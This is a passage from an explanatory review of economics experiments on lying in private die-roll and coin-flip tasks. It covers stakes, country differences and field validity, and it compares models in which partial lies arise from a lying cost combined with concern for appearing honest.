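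Their study had 1,303 participants and prizes of up to 50 dollars. Abeler and colleagues compared the two versions using 16 treatments with 1,200 people. Standardized reports were 0.173 higher (standard error 0.034) when people reported on their thoughts. In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) summarize the result on stakes: lying increased with the payoff once people had no need to fear exposure.

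The two versions may differ in more than fear of exposure. People can more easily persuade themselves that they had been thinking of a 4 than that the die in front of them shows a 4. The advantage of reporting on thoughts was also smaller across all the studies, at 0.051, and could be due to chance after allowing for similarities between treatments from the same study.

Still, other experiments suggest the chance of exposure matters. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* compared a random draw on the participant's screen with a task in which participants first chose a color in their minds. Differences between treatments were harder to detect when the website could record the draw, apparently because being observable had a strong effect on its own.

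Le Maux and colleagues tested how stakes affect lying with 560 people in France. Participants clicked on boxes that hid the numbers 1 to 6, and reported the first number they had uncovered. The computer recorded the true number. They did this 20 times. Depending on the group, the reports paid 10 to 60 cents, 1 to 6 euros, or 4 to 24 euros. Lying was much less common at the highest stakes than at the other two levels.

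Their model shows how bigger prizes can reduce lying. Suppose someone sees a 3 and considers reporting a 6. They would gain 3 euros by lying if each point paid one euro, and 12 euros if each point paid four. But the total they claim would also rise, from 6 euros to 24. People may worry more about their reputation when they claim more. Since the gain rises by 9 euros and the claim by 18, the bigger prize makes this lie less attractive if each additional euro claimed adds more than 50 cents' worth of worry.

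Recent research has not settled whether stakes affect lying. The 2026 British experiment, *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying*, found no effect of stakes in an ordinary die-roll task, as most earlier experiments had. Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo (2026) registered a larger online test, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, in April. They planned to assign 1,250 people to five groups, four with real or hypothetical prizes of $1 or $10 and one with no prize. The registry entry, last updated that month, gave no results. With 250 people per group, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share who report the winning number, so it could easily miss a smaller effect.

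An average that stays flat as the prize grows could also hide changes in opposite directions. Le Maux and colleagues cite research by Hilbig and Thielmann suggesting that some people lie more as the prize grows, some lie less and others ignore its size. For ordinary private die rolls with prizes of a few dollars, the evidence supports little or no average effect of prize size, but it doesn't show that each person would make the same report whatever the prize.

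### Differences between countries

In the meta-study by Abeler and colleagues, average standardized reports range from about 0.1 to about 0.5 across countries with a reasonable amount of data. Even at the top of this range, people gave up about half of the possible gain. Adding country to their statistical model raises the share of variation in reports that it explains from 37% to 46%.

Ranking countries by honesty would be risky because, while some researchers ran the same experiment in many countries, others recruited whoever was available where they worked. Gerlach and colleagues found that most experiments in their collection took place in the United States, Germany and other rich Western countries, and that 77% used students.

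The type of task may also affect the comparison. Gerlach and colleagues point to two large international studies with different results. Gächter and Schulz used a die in 23 countries and found that an index of national corruption predicted people's reports. A 16-country study led by Pascual-Ezama used a coin and found no such relationship. The results may differ because a die allows partial lies. But the coin study also paid in chocolate truffles worth about 27 cents each, and people may treat lying for chocolate differently from lying for money.

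### Cheating outside the laboratory

Abeler and colleagues cite six studies as evidence that behavior in the task correlates well with cheating elsewhere. In one, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval studied 384 people in France and found that cheating in the laboratory predicted fraud on public transport. Another, by Hanna and Wang, used a die task with 826 people in India to study dishonesty and the choice of a public service career.

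A single report is a poor measure of one person's honesty, so a modest correlation may reflect a stronger relationship. Suppose 30% of people would lie about a losing coin flip and the rest never would. About 65% will claim a win, but fewer than half of those are willing to lie. If willing liars dodge fares 40 percentage points more often than others, people who claim a win will do so only about 18 points more often than people who admit a loss.

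A laboratory task may not predict how much people lie outside the laboratory, even if it identifies who is more likely to cheat. After adjusting for other differences, Gerlach and colleagues found that standardized reports were 0.13 lower in field experiments than in laboratory ones, mainly because of coin flips and sender-receiver games.

There is less evidence that partial lying in particular predicts behavior outside the laboratory. Three of the six studies used a draw with only two outcomes, so a person making a single report could not lie partially. Those three studies can link willingness to cheat with behavior elsewhere, but they can't show whether someone who reports a 2 as a 5 also pads an expense claim by a believable amount.

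## How a wish to appear honest can produce partial lies

In Zurich and in almost all of the pooled experiments with six equally likely outcomes, people claimed the second-highest payment (a 4 in Zurich) more often than they would have if everyone had reported honestly. Bigger lies may feel worse, which would explain why some people stop short of the maximum. But this may not explain the excess of 4s, because people who roll a 4 can lie too, and each of them who claims a 5 reduces the number of 4s reported.

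### Why a dislike of bigger lies may not be enough

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi consider a person who weighs the money gained by lying against a discomfort that grows with the gain. Suppose that the discomfort of gaining *g* francs by lying is equivalent to losing *g*²/4 francs. A one-franc lie then leaves the person 75 centimes better off, a two-franc lie one franc, and a three-franc lie 75 centimes again. This person will therefore overstate their earnings by two francs whenever possible.

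Now take 600 such people, 100 for each roll. The 100 who roll a 2 claim a 4, and the 100 who roll a 4 claim a 5, since a one-franc lie is still worth telling. So 100 people report a 4, the same number as if everyone had been honest.

The arrivals and departures cancel in this way whatever amount a person likes to add. For other people, each extra franc of gain may add less discomfort than the one before. They either tell the truth or report a 5, so they don't add to the number of 4s. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi conclude that no mixture of these people, honest people and income maximizers can raise the share of 4s above a sixth.

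Abeler and colleagues prove that a lying cost can produce the excess after all, if every lie carries a fixed cost as well as one that grows with its size. If the fixed cost in the example is 90 centimes, a two-franc lie still leaves the person 10 centimes better off, but a one-franc lie now leaves them 15 centimes worse off. People who roll a 2 still claim a 4, while people who roll a 4 report it truthfully because they could gain only one franc by lying. The count at 4 doubles to 200 out of 600. A group that also contained honest people would show a smaller excess.

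Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi themselves concede that partial lying could also be explained by a discomfort that depends on the size of a lie relative to how much the person could have exaggerated. Someone who rolls a 1 and reports a 3 has moved from the top five-sixths of outcomes to the top three-sixths, a relative lie of 2/5. On this measure, raising a 4 to a 5 is as big a lie as raising a 0 to a 3, so people who roll a 4 have good reason to report it truthfully. If the discomfort rises steeply enough with the relative lie, 4s can be reported more often than chance predicts. But Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ask why anyone would feel this way, and suggest that people dislike looking like liars and expect high reports to arouse suspicion.

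The excess of 4s therefore can't show by itself that people care about appearances. Abeler and colleagues use other experiments to reject explanations based on lying costs alone.

### A model with both a lying cost and suspicion

To show how the two motives could work together, Abeler and colleagues calibrate a simple model for an ordinary die that pays 1 to 6. A person's utility, or overall satisfaction measured in units of payment, is

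utility = report − 3 (if the report is false) − *θ* × (share of liars at that report).

The 3 is how much a person minds lying itself, which is the same for everyone. The last term is the reputation concern, where *θ* (theta) is how much a person would mind being seen as definitely a liar. The value of *θ* is spread evenly across people from 0 to 12.

In the solution to the model, about 15% of reported 5s and 37% of reported 6s are false, and all lower reports are true. Someone who rolls a 1 then faces these options:

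| Report | Utility after rolling a 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 1 |
| 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 5 | 5 − 3 − 0.15*θ* = 2 − 0.15*θ* |
| 6 | 6 − 3 − 0.37*θ* = 3 − 0.37*θ* |

Claiming a 6 pays one unit more than claiming a 5 but brings 0.22*θ* more suspicion, so it is the better lie if *θ* is below 1/0.22, or about 4.5. Claiming a 5 is better than telling the truth if *θ* is below 1/0.15, or about 6.7. People who mind suspicion little therefore tell the maximal lie, people with a *θ* between about 4.5 and 6.7 tell a partial lie, and the rest truthfully report the 1. Claiming a 2 or a 3 would be worse than telling the truth, and claiming a 4 would be only as good.

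For someone who rolls a 2, telling the truth is worth 2. Claiming a 6 is worth 3 − 0.37*θ*, which is better than the truth if *θ* is below about 2.7. Claiming a 5 is worth 2 − 0.15*θ*, which is never better than the truth, so nobody who rolls a 2 lies partially. Someone who rolls a 3 or more can't gain more than the lying cost, so they don't lie.

Because *θ* is spread evenly from 0 to 12, these thresholds translate directly into numbers of people. Of 100 people who roll a 1, about 38 claim a 6 (4.5/12), 18 claim a 5 (2.2/12) and 44 tell the truth. Of 100 who roll a 2, about 22 claim a 6. For 600 people, that gives:

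| Number | True reports | False reports | Total | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 0 | 44 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 78 | 0 | 78 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 100 | 18 | 118 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 160 | 0.27 |

The calculation began with assumed liar shares, so the last step is to check them. Of the 118 reported 5s, 18 are false, which is 15%. Of the 160 reported 6s, 60 are false, which matches the assumed 37% apart from rounding. People therefore expect as much suspicion as their own behavior justifies, which economists call an equilibrium.

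Other starting assumptions would lead people to behave in ways that prove the assumptions wrong. If nobody suspected any report, all 200 people who rolled a 1 or a 2 would claim a 6, and two thirds of the 6s would be false. If people came to expect that but still trusted 5s, only those with a *θ* below 1.5 would claim a 6. Almost everyone else who rolled a 1 would claim a 5, and nearly half of the 5s would be false, so claiming a 5 would no longer be a good way for a liar to appear honest.

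### What the calibration does and does not explain

The predicted shares come close to the pooled data, including the excess at the second-highest number. Producing them takes only 18 partial lies, or 3% of the 600 reports. In total, 78 reports are false. In the model, 56% of people would lie if they rolled a 1, but most of them roll something better and have no need to lie.

Both motives are necessary for the fit. Without the reputation concern, everyone who rolled a 1 or a 2 would claim a 6, half of all reports would be 6s, and there would be no excess of 5s. Without the aversion to lying, people with the same *θ* would prefer the same report whatever they had rolled. Only a sixth of the people making any given report would have rolled that number, so every report would be equally suspicious. Nobody would accept a lower payment, because doing so would not improve their reputation. Everyone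 would therefore make the same report, which never happens in real experiments.

Abeler and colleagues offer the calibration as a demonstration and don't claim to have found the best values. Because they could adjust two numbers, the lying cost and the range of *θ*, a decent fit to six shares is only modest evidence. If the lying cost were slightly below the 3 they chose, claiming a 4 would beat admitting to a 1, and some liars would stop at 4 instead.

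### Liars who spread out over the top numbers

*Disguising Lies* (Khalmetski and Sliwka, 2017) uses the same two motives, but in its model everyone minds suspicion equally and people differ in their fixed cost of lying. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel independently developed a similar model.

If everyone minds suspicion equally, all the numbers that liars claim must be equally attractive to them. Otherwise they would all move to the best one and make it more suspicious. Take the Zurich payments, and suppose that being taken for a certain liar is as bad as losing 4 francs. One possible equilibrium has a quarter of the 4s and half of the 5s false:

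- claiming a 4 is worth 4 − 4 × 0.25 = 3 francs
- claiming a 5 is worth 5 − 4 × 0.50 = 3 francs.

Falsely claiming a 4 or a 5 is worth 3 francs to a liar, minus a personal lying cost. Someone who rolled the number that pays nothing will lie if that cost is below 3 francs, and someone who rolled a 2 will lie only if it is below 1 franc. A person who rolled a 4 has no reason to claim a 5, because the added suspicion cancels out the extra franc and the lie itself has a cost. So everyone who rolls a 4 or a 5 tells the truth.

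In a group of 600, this gives 133 reports of 4 and 200 of 5, or 22% and 33%. The Zurich shares were 27% and 35%. The example can't produce more 4s than this, because if more than a quarter of them were false, a liar would do better to claim a 3, which nobody doubts. Some liars would then claim 3s, but in Zurich people claimed 3 francs less often than chance would predict. Khalmetski and Sliwka report a good fit to the Zurich data with few adjustable numbers, and the mismatch here is modest, but the share of 4s in Zurich is still somewhat higher than this mechanism would most naturally produce.

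Khalmetski and Sliwka describe liars as randomizing over the top reports, but no individual has to randomize. The totals would be the same if some liars always claimed a 4 and others always claimed a 5, so the model determines how many false 4s there are but not who reports them. In the calibration by Abeler and colleagues, by contrast, the partial liars are the people with a moderate concern for reputation who rolled the worst number.

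In the model, as people care more about their reputation, fewer of them lie, but those who do spread over a wider range of numbers. When the concern is very weak, every liar claims the maximum, because the last franc matters more to them than avoiding certain suspicion. In the limit of strong concern, liars use every number except the lowest. An audience that needs to be completely sure of a report before acting on it could therefore be worse off, even though lies are rarer. A stronger aversion to lying itself also makes lies rarer, but it narrows the range of numbers that liars report.

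Khalmetski and Sliwka show that the equilibrium in this model keeps the same form if lying has, besides its fixed cost, a constant cost for each franc of exaggeration. For example, a cost of 50 centimes per franc has the same effect as doubling both the fixed lying cost and the concern about suspicion.

Nobody in the model reports less than they rolled. *Lying to appear honest*, an experiment in which participants had several chances to lie, found such downward lies when little money was at stake. This result fits the models' general idea that people want to appear honest, but not their exact predictions.

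### When a bigger suspected lie hurts more

An audience might think worse of someone who turned a 0 into a 5 than of someone who turned a 4 into a 5. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, build a model on this idea. People dislike being suspected of cheating in proportion to the amount the audience thinks they gained:

utility = payment − *θ* × (average amount by which people making that report have cheated).

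Here *θ* is the same for everyone, and there is no lying cost. Complete honesty can't last, because the audience would trust every 5, and anyone could then claim a 5 without being suspected of lying. If *θ* is below 1, everyone claims the maximum. If it is above 2, there is an equilibrium in which at least some people make each possible report and nobody reports less than their true number.

With *θ* set to 3, everyone who rolled less than a 5 claims a 5 with probability one quarter. In a group of 600, 100 people report a 5 truthfully and 125 report it falsely, 25 from each of the five lower rolls. The 125 liars gain 3 francs each on average. Spread over all 225 reports of 5, the average suspected gain is 1.67 francs, and three times this amount cancels the 5-franc payment. For reports of 4, the average suspected gain is 1.33 francs, and three times that cancels the 4-franc payment. Every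 report is worth zero overall, the same as admitting to the worst roll.

The equilibrium can be worked out for the other numbers in the same way:

| Payment claimed (francs) | Model with *θ* = 3 | Zurich participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The model matches the reports of 4 strikingly well, given that it has one adjustable number and treats everyone as identical. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg take this as a sign that honest people, partial liars and income maximizers need not be different types. But the model implies only about seven reports of 0 among 389 people, and there were 25, far too many to be due to chance. It also cannot account for the differences in honesty that seemed to exist among the people who took part twice.

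The model also gives people no positive reason to be honest. Every report is worth the same to them in equilibrium, so a person who rolls a 4 gains nothing by saying so, and does so three quarters of the time only because the equilibrium requires that frequency. If people differed even slightly in *θ*, nearly everyone would have a single favorite report and would make it whatever they had rolled. A dislike of lying itself, which Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg leave out to isolate the effect of suspicion, would give people a reason to prefer the truth.

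The model also has many other equilibria. In one, everyone reports a 0, because the audience would assume that anyone who claimed more was cheating. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg choose the equilibrium in the table as the most plausible, so part of the good fit comes from that choice. In Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, every equilibrium gives the same distribution of reports.

Most die-roll experiments have found that higher stakes have little or no average effect on lying. This is one point in favor of Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, in which the equilibria don't depend on the stakes because tripling the payments triples both the gain from a lie and the gain that the audience suspects. In Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, higher stakes always lead to more lying. That model could fit the experimental results if lying costs and reputation concerns grew in proportion to the prize, but this would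 be an extra assumption.

The models also give different estimates of how common partial lies are. With *θ* at 3, about half of all reports are false in the model of Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, and about 30% of participants tell a partial lie, compared with 3% in the calibration by Abeler and colleagues. Some of this gap is because the Zurich participants lied more than people in the pooled studies. But much of it comes from lies that cancel out in the counts, so a good fit to the reports is weak evidence about the number of partial liars.

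### Wanting to seem like a good person

So far the audience has considered whether a particular report is a lie, but it might instead consider what kind of person would make that report. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) models people who differ in how much they dislike lying and who want the audience to think they dislike it a lot. Abeler and colleagues had considered a general version of this idea and could not rule it out.

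Fries gives the example of students who write to a professor that they are too sick to take an exam. Some are sick, some are healthy but have an emergency, and some just don't want to take the exam. The professor can't tell them apart, so a student's reputation depends on how many of the messages are true and on what the liars are like.

Suppose that students' honesty averages 5 on some scale, and that 60 of 100 messages are true. If the 40 liars average 2, the professor's best guess about anyone who writes is

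0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8.

If an illness goes around and 80 of the messages are true, the guess rises to 4.4. Fries calls this the credibility effect. Suppose instead that more of the liars have an emergency. Fairly honest students will lie for a strong enough reason, so the average honesty of the liars might rise from 2 to 3. The guess then rises to 4.2, although just as many messages are false. Fries calls this the honor-stigma effect. It is absent from models in which people care only about the chance that they lied.

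In a die-roll task, the least honest people are the most willing to claim the top number falsely, which gives that number a bad name. Some liars will then give up a little money for the better reputation that comes with a lower claim. The resulting pattern is much like the one in Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, with lies spread over the top numbers. Reports from an ordinary die-roll experiment are therefore of little help in deciding between the two ideas. Fries identifies three changes that would help:

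| Change | If people want to seem not to have lied | If people want to seem of good character |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest outcome becomes more likely | Less lying | Lying can increase |
| Some people with extremely high lying costs join the group | More lying | Less lying |
| The audience becomes more certain of people's characters | Lying could go either way | More lying |

When the lowest outcome becomes more likely, high reports become less credible, which discourages lying in both models. But people with the lowest outcome have the most to gain from lying, so even some fairly honest ones will lie. If more of the liars come from this group, being taken for a liar is less disgraceful.

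Adding extremely honest people makes high reports more credible, so others attract less suspicion when they lie. But it also improves the reputation of anyone who admits to a bad outcome, so people who care about appearing to have good character give up more by lying. Someone whose character the audience already knows has less reputation to lose by lying, because the audience learns little from one report.

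Fries explains how experiments could separate the two effects even if the researcher never learns the true outcomes. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the three predictions yet, and the earlier evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Feess and Kerzenmacher, only some of the people who lost a virtual coin toss could claim a win. When more of them could, a smaller share did, as one would expect if people worry that a claim won't be believed. This result supports the credibility effect, which both kinds of model include.

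Experiments that told participants how often others had lied are harder to explain by credibility alone. If people care only about being believed, learning that lies are common should make them lie less, because a high report is then more suspicious. Fries cites three such studies that usually found no average effect, but people who had underestimated how much others lied became more likely to lie, and people who had overestimated it became less likely to. Learning that lying is common may make it seem less shameful, because it suggests that even fairly decent people do it. Le Maux and colleagues likewise found that participants responded to information about others when the computer recorded every true outcome, so credibility could play no part. But people might simply be copying one another, and these studies were not designed to distinguish that from a concern about character.

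## Four tests that separate the explanations

We can't tell from the pooled reports why people hold back, because too many explanations fit the data. Abeler and colleagues worked out eleven models that can reproduce all four of their meta-study's findings, including the excess of second-highest reports. In several of these models, nobody cares about looking honest. They then looked for situations in which the models make different predictions, and ran new experiments with 1,610 students at the universities of Nottingham and Oxford.

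### What the eleven models predict

The simplest model contains only a lying cost, which may be fixed or may grow with the size of the lie.

Four models involve comparisons with other people. In two of them, lying feels less bad when others lie more. In the other two, people dislike earning much more or much less than average, and one of these also assumes that people dislike lying.

Another four explanations involve an audience. People may want to seem truthful, or to seem like people who find lying hard, and both of these explanations also assume that people dislike lying itself. People may also want to avoid seeming greedy, or they may feel guilty about claiming more than the audience expected.

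One of the last two models assumes that people only want money but sometimes choose the wrong number by mistake. The other assumes that people dislike lying and also compare their payment with what they had expected, so a low draw disappoints them more if a high one was likely.

The table shows what each model predicts when there are two possible payments. "More lying" means a larger share of the people who draw the low payment lie. "Same reports" means the share claiming the high payment stays the same, because what people draw has no effect on what they report.

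| Model | High draws become more likely | People think high reports are more common | Experimenter can recover the draw | Downward lies when the draw is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying cost only | Same lying rate | No change | No change | No |
| Lying feels better if others lie | Less lying | More high reports | No change | No |
| The same, but counting only people who could gain by lying | Same lying rate | More high reports | No change | No |
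| Dislike of unequal pay | Same reports | More high reports | No change | Yes |
| Dislike of unequal pay, plus lying cost | More lying | More high reports | No change | Possible |
| Wish to seem truthful, plus lying cost | More lying | Any result | Change | No |
| Wish to seem of honest character, plus lying cost | More lying | Any result | Change | Possible |
| Wish not to seem greedy | Same reports | Any result | No change | Yes |
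| Guilt about exceeding expectations | Same reports | More high reports | No change | Yes |
| Mistakes | Same reports | No change | No change | Yes |
| Disappointment, plus lying cost | Any result | No change | No change | No |
| **What happened** | **More lying** | **No clear change** | **Lower reports** | **None** |

### Raising the chance of a high draw

In the first test, participants filled in a questionnaire, put 50 numbered chips into an envelope, shook it and drew one. They put the chip back, wrote its number on a payment sheet and took the sheet to an experimenter waiting outside. A chip marked 4 paid £4 and a chip marked 10 paid £10. Five of the chips were 10s for one group, and 30 were 10s for the other.

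The groups had 146 and 328 people, so that about 131 people in each should have drawn a 4. In the first group 80 people reported a 4, and in the second only 43 did. If nobody lied downward, the estimated lying rates among people who drew a 4 are:

1 − 80/131 = 39% when 10% of the chips were 10s

1 − 43/131 = 67% when 60% of the chips were 10s.

Chance could not plausibly produce a gap this large. Even if unlucky draws had given only 114 people in the second group a 4, the lying rate there would still be 62%. The gap was also about the same size at both universities.

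A lying cost alone can't explain this result. In both groups, someone who draws a 4 gains £6 by claiming a 10 and should feel the same discomfort about the lie, whatever the other 49 chips in the envelope are. The explanation still fails if bigger lies feel worse or some people mind lying more than others, because neither differs between the groups. If 39% of the people who drew a 4 had lied in both groups, about 80 people in the second group would have reported a 4. The actual number was 43.

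The chips do affect how believable a claim is, and a liar in the second group attracted much less suspicion than one in the first. In the first group, 66 people claimed £10 but only about 15 would have drawn it, so nearly four in five of the claims were false. In the second group, 285 people claimed £10 and about 197 would have drawn it, so about three in ten were false.

Abeler and colleagues fitted a model that combines a fixed lying cost with a concern about suspicion to the die-roll data. The model predicts lying rates of about 24% and 60% for the two groups. The direction and rough size of the increase are right, but both predicted rates are too low.

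The test also counts against the idea that lying feels better when others do it. Fewer people in the second group had any need to lie, and an estimated 27% of all participants there lied, compared with 35% in the first group. If people lied more when lying was more common, those who drew a 4 in the second group should have lied less than those who drew a 4 in the first. The models in which the draw has no effect on the report fit the results even less well. They predict that the same share would claim £10 in both groups, but 45% did in the first and 87% in the second.

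This test does not rule out two rival explanations. When most people receive £10, someone who dislikes unequal pay has more reason to avoid being left with £4, and someone who expected £10 may lie to avoid disappointment.

A second experiment, with 284 people and chips numbered from 1 to 10, gave weaker evidence that a lying cost alone doesn't explain the results. Both groups had five chips for each number from 1 to 6. The other 20 chips were mostly 7s for one group and mostly 10s for the other. Someone who draws a 3 can tell the same lies in either group, so if a lying cost were the only deterrent, the same share of each group should report a number from 1 to 6. The share was 24% when most of the high chips were 7s and 14% when most were 10s. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

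### Changing what people believe about others

For the second test, Abeler and colleagues tried to change what people believed about other participants' reports. Earlier experiments had done this by showing people real results, but to create a large difference in beliefs that way, a researcher may have to present unusual results as typical, which would mislead participants. Abeler and colleagues instead used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered.

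The 340 participants read a description of the task with five 10s among the 50 chips. One group imagined that 20% or 30% of people had claimed £10, and the other group imagined 70% or 80%. Both groups answered questions about these results, such as how many of the claims were true and why someone might lie. They then learned that the experiment had really taken place the year before, and guessed what share of people had claimed £10. A guess within three percentage points earned £3. Finally, they did the task themselves.

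The anchors shifted participants' guesses, which averaged 41% in the low-anchor group and 62% in the high-anchor group. But their own reports hardly differed. In the low-anchor group 55% claimed £10, compared with 49% in the high-anchor group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if people copied each other.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The 95% interval for the effect of the higher anchors runs from a fall of 16.5 points to a rise of 5.

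This still rules out a strong tendency to follow others. Abeler and colleagues calculated what would happen if the discomfort of lying halved whenever lying became twice as common. With the other numbers fitted to the first test, the higher anchors should have increased claims of £10 by 21 points. The experiment can't exclude weaker versions of the idea, which predict smaller increases. Some people may also have given a higher guess without thinking any differently about their own choice.

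The result doesn't show whether people want to seem truthful, because the model in which they do allows any outcome here. Someone who believes that claims of £10 are common may conclude that many of them are lies, which makes claiming £10 more embarrassing. But they may also conclude that people who really draw a 10 are willing to report it, which makes the claim more believable.

### Why other belief experiments disagree

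In *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, Rauhut (2013) used a dice experiment to measure participants' beliefs about undetected lies, and told some of them how much others had lied. Rauhut concluded that this information can spread dishonesty among people who had underestimated lying and restore honesty among those who had overestimated it. Two other experiments that showed people real results, one by Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut and one by Gächter and Schulz, found no effect on average.

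Abeler and colleagues point out a weakness in Rauhut's comparison. Whether participants learned that lying was more common than they thought depended on their initial guess, not on random assignment. People who expect little lying may differ in other ways from people who expect a lot. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Fries cites work by Bicchieri and colleagues suggesting that people excuse their own lies by choosing to believe that others lie.

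Fries explains the mixed results by distinguishing between wanting people to believe a report and wanting to seem like an honest person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's honesty is spread evenly from 0 to 10, one person in ten draws the high payment, and everyone with honesty below 4 lies after a low draw. Of 100 people, 10 claim the high payment truthfully and 36 claim it falsely. The average honesty of these 46 people is about 2.7, while people who admit to a low draw average 7, so someone who lies about a low draw seems about 4.3 points less honest than someone who admits to it.

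Now suppose that someone hears that "nobody is perfect" and comes to believe that honesty only runs from 0 to 8. They now expect half of the people with low draws to lie:

| | Honesty runs from 0 to 10 | Honesty runs from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high claims that are false | 78% | 82% |
| Average honesty of people who claim the high payment | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Average honesty of people who admit a low draw | 7.0 | 6.0 |
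| Reputation lost by lying | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The high claim is now slightly less believable, so someone who only wants others to believe their report has more reason to tell the truth. But admitting to a low draw also seems less admirable, so someone who wants to be seen as an honest person loses less by lying.

Other news about people's honesty can have the opposite effect. If someone learns that lying is somewhat harder for everybody than they had thought, high claims become more believable, while the gap between liars and honest people stays about the same. They then have more reason to lie, even though they expect others to lie less. In Fries's model, people's response to a statistic about lying therefore depends on what they infer from it about others.

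This could explain why the average effect is often close to zero, but an explanation that allows movement in either direction is hard to test. Fries acknowledges that it is hard to imagine a result from this kind of information experiment that would contradict the model. One suggestion is to give everyone the same statistic and vary only the interpretation that comes with it.

### Making the draw recoverable

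The third and fourth tests used the same experiment, with 288 people and payments from £1 to £10, all equally likely. In the unobserved version, 155 people drew a chip from an envelope and wrote its number on a payment sheet, as in the first test.

In the observed version, a computer made the draw for 133 people. With no experimenter in the room, each person chose a desk and found an envelope there with ten £1 coins. After the draw, they were supposed to take as many coins as the number on their chip, and they left without signing anything or meeting anyone. The experimenter later counted the coins left at each desk and compared the count with the number its computer had drawn. This showed whether the person at a desk had lied, but not who they were.

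The anonymity was meant to remove the fear of punishment, such as exclusion from future experiments. Another 69 people did the observed task without anonymity. Somewhat fewer of them lied, but the difference could be due to chance.

If people care only about their lying cost, or about how they compare with others, it shouldn't matter whether the experimenter can recover the draw, because they know they are lying either way. But it matters a great deal to people who want to seem truthful. In private, the audience can't distinguish a liar from someone who makes the same report honestly, but it can identify each lie once the draw is recoverable. For an ordinary die, the calibrated model implies that 56% of people who roll a 1 will lie in private, but only 17% will if the audience can see the roll.

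Reports were considerably lower in the observed version, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel found a similar effect in parallel experiments.

The two versions differed in other ways, though. Someone with an envelope of chips could draw again and report the better number, while the computer made a single draw. People also wrote down a number in one version and took coins in the other. The instructions in the observed version didn't mention that the experimenter could look up the draw, so participants had to think of this themselves. Some may not have, so the full effect of being observed could be larger than the experiment suggests.

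### Nobody lied downward

In the observed version, Abeler and colleagues could compare the number of coins each person took with the number they had drawn. Nobody took less than they had drawn, which is a problem for four of the models. If people wanted to avoid seeming greedy, felt guilty about taking more than the audience expected, or disliked being far above the average, some of those who drew a 9 should have taken less. If people merely made mistakes, some of the mistakes should have cost them money.

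With about 120 people who could have lied downward, the true rate could still be as high as 2% or 3%, and it could be higher in a truly private task. When the audience knows the draw, a downward lie gives up money and makes the person a known liar. In private, a lower report may look more honest, which could give people who care a lot about suspicion a reason to make one. The result therefore can't confirm that nobody lies downward in private, which is the assumption behind the first test's lying rates.

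### The two models that survive

Only two of the eleven models are consistent with the results of all four tests. Both combine an aversion to lying with a concern for reputation. In one, people want the audience to believe that they told the truth this time, and in the other, that they are people who find lying hard. The four tests can't distinguish between these two models.

The evidence against some models is stronger than the evidence against others. A pure lying cost fails the first and third tests, and the 10-chip experiment also counts against it. Most of the other rejected models fail three or four tests, so they would still fail at least two if one of the results turned out to be wrong.

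The case against disappointment is weaker. Only the third of the four tests contradicts it, and that test changed several things at once. Abeler and colleagues also have some evidence against it from a separate experiment in 2013, in which 155 people reported ten coin flips. They had a 50% chance of earning £1 for each tail they reported, and otherwise received a fixed amount, £4 in one group and £8 in the other. Under the disappointment explanation, the £8 group should have lied more, because people who expect more money are more disappointed by a low payment. But the two groups reported almost the same number of tails on average, 6.49 in the £8 group and 6.36 in the £4 group.

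The explanation that combines a dislike of unequal pay with a lying cost is also harder to dismiss than most. It passes the first test and is consistent with the result of the fourth, so the evidence against it comes only from the second test, which has limited power, and the third.

The list of eleven models also omits some possibilities, including Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's idea that people dislike being suspected of a large gain. In its simplest form, everyone minds this equally, so when the audience knows the draw, everyone should either tell the truth or claim the maximum, depending on how much they mind. But some people in the observed version lied while others with the same draw were honest. The idea could still fit these results if people differ in how much they mind suspicion.

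### Partial lies that disguise nothing

In the observed version, about 60% of the people who lied took all £10 and the rest took less, a split the calibrated model can't explain.

In the model, people settle for less than the maximum because a smaller claim is more believable. When the experimenter can recover the draw, taking £9 after drawing a 3 is as obviously a lie as taking £10, and it earns a pound less. The model therefore predicts that every liar will take all ten coins. Abeler and colleagues describe this prediction as similar to their data, but that overstates the match, since two in five liars took fewer than ten.

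Fries also treats partial lies as a minor exception. Fries sees a "missing middle" in the results of observed experiments, where people mostly tell the truth or claim the maximum, and uses this to justify a model in which a given person is equally averse to all lies. The model leaves out a large minority of the liars in this experiment, though it may still be a reasonable simplification.

Perhaps bigger lies feel worse. The surviving models allow this in their general form, and only the calibrated version assumes that every lie causes the same discomfort. To explain partial lying, however, discomfort would have to rise faster than the gain. If each extra pound added 50 pence of discomfort, taking all £10 would still be the best lie. But someone whose discomfort grows with the square of the gain, like the person in the earlier example who always overstated their earnings by two francs, would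 lie partially even if everyone knew they were lying. If such people are common, some of the partial lies in private tasks are not attempts to look honest either, and the calibrated model's estimate that only 3% of die-roll reports are partial lies may be too low.

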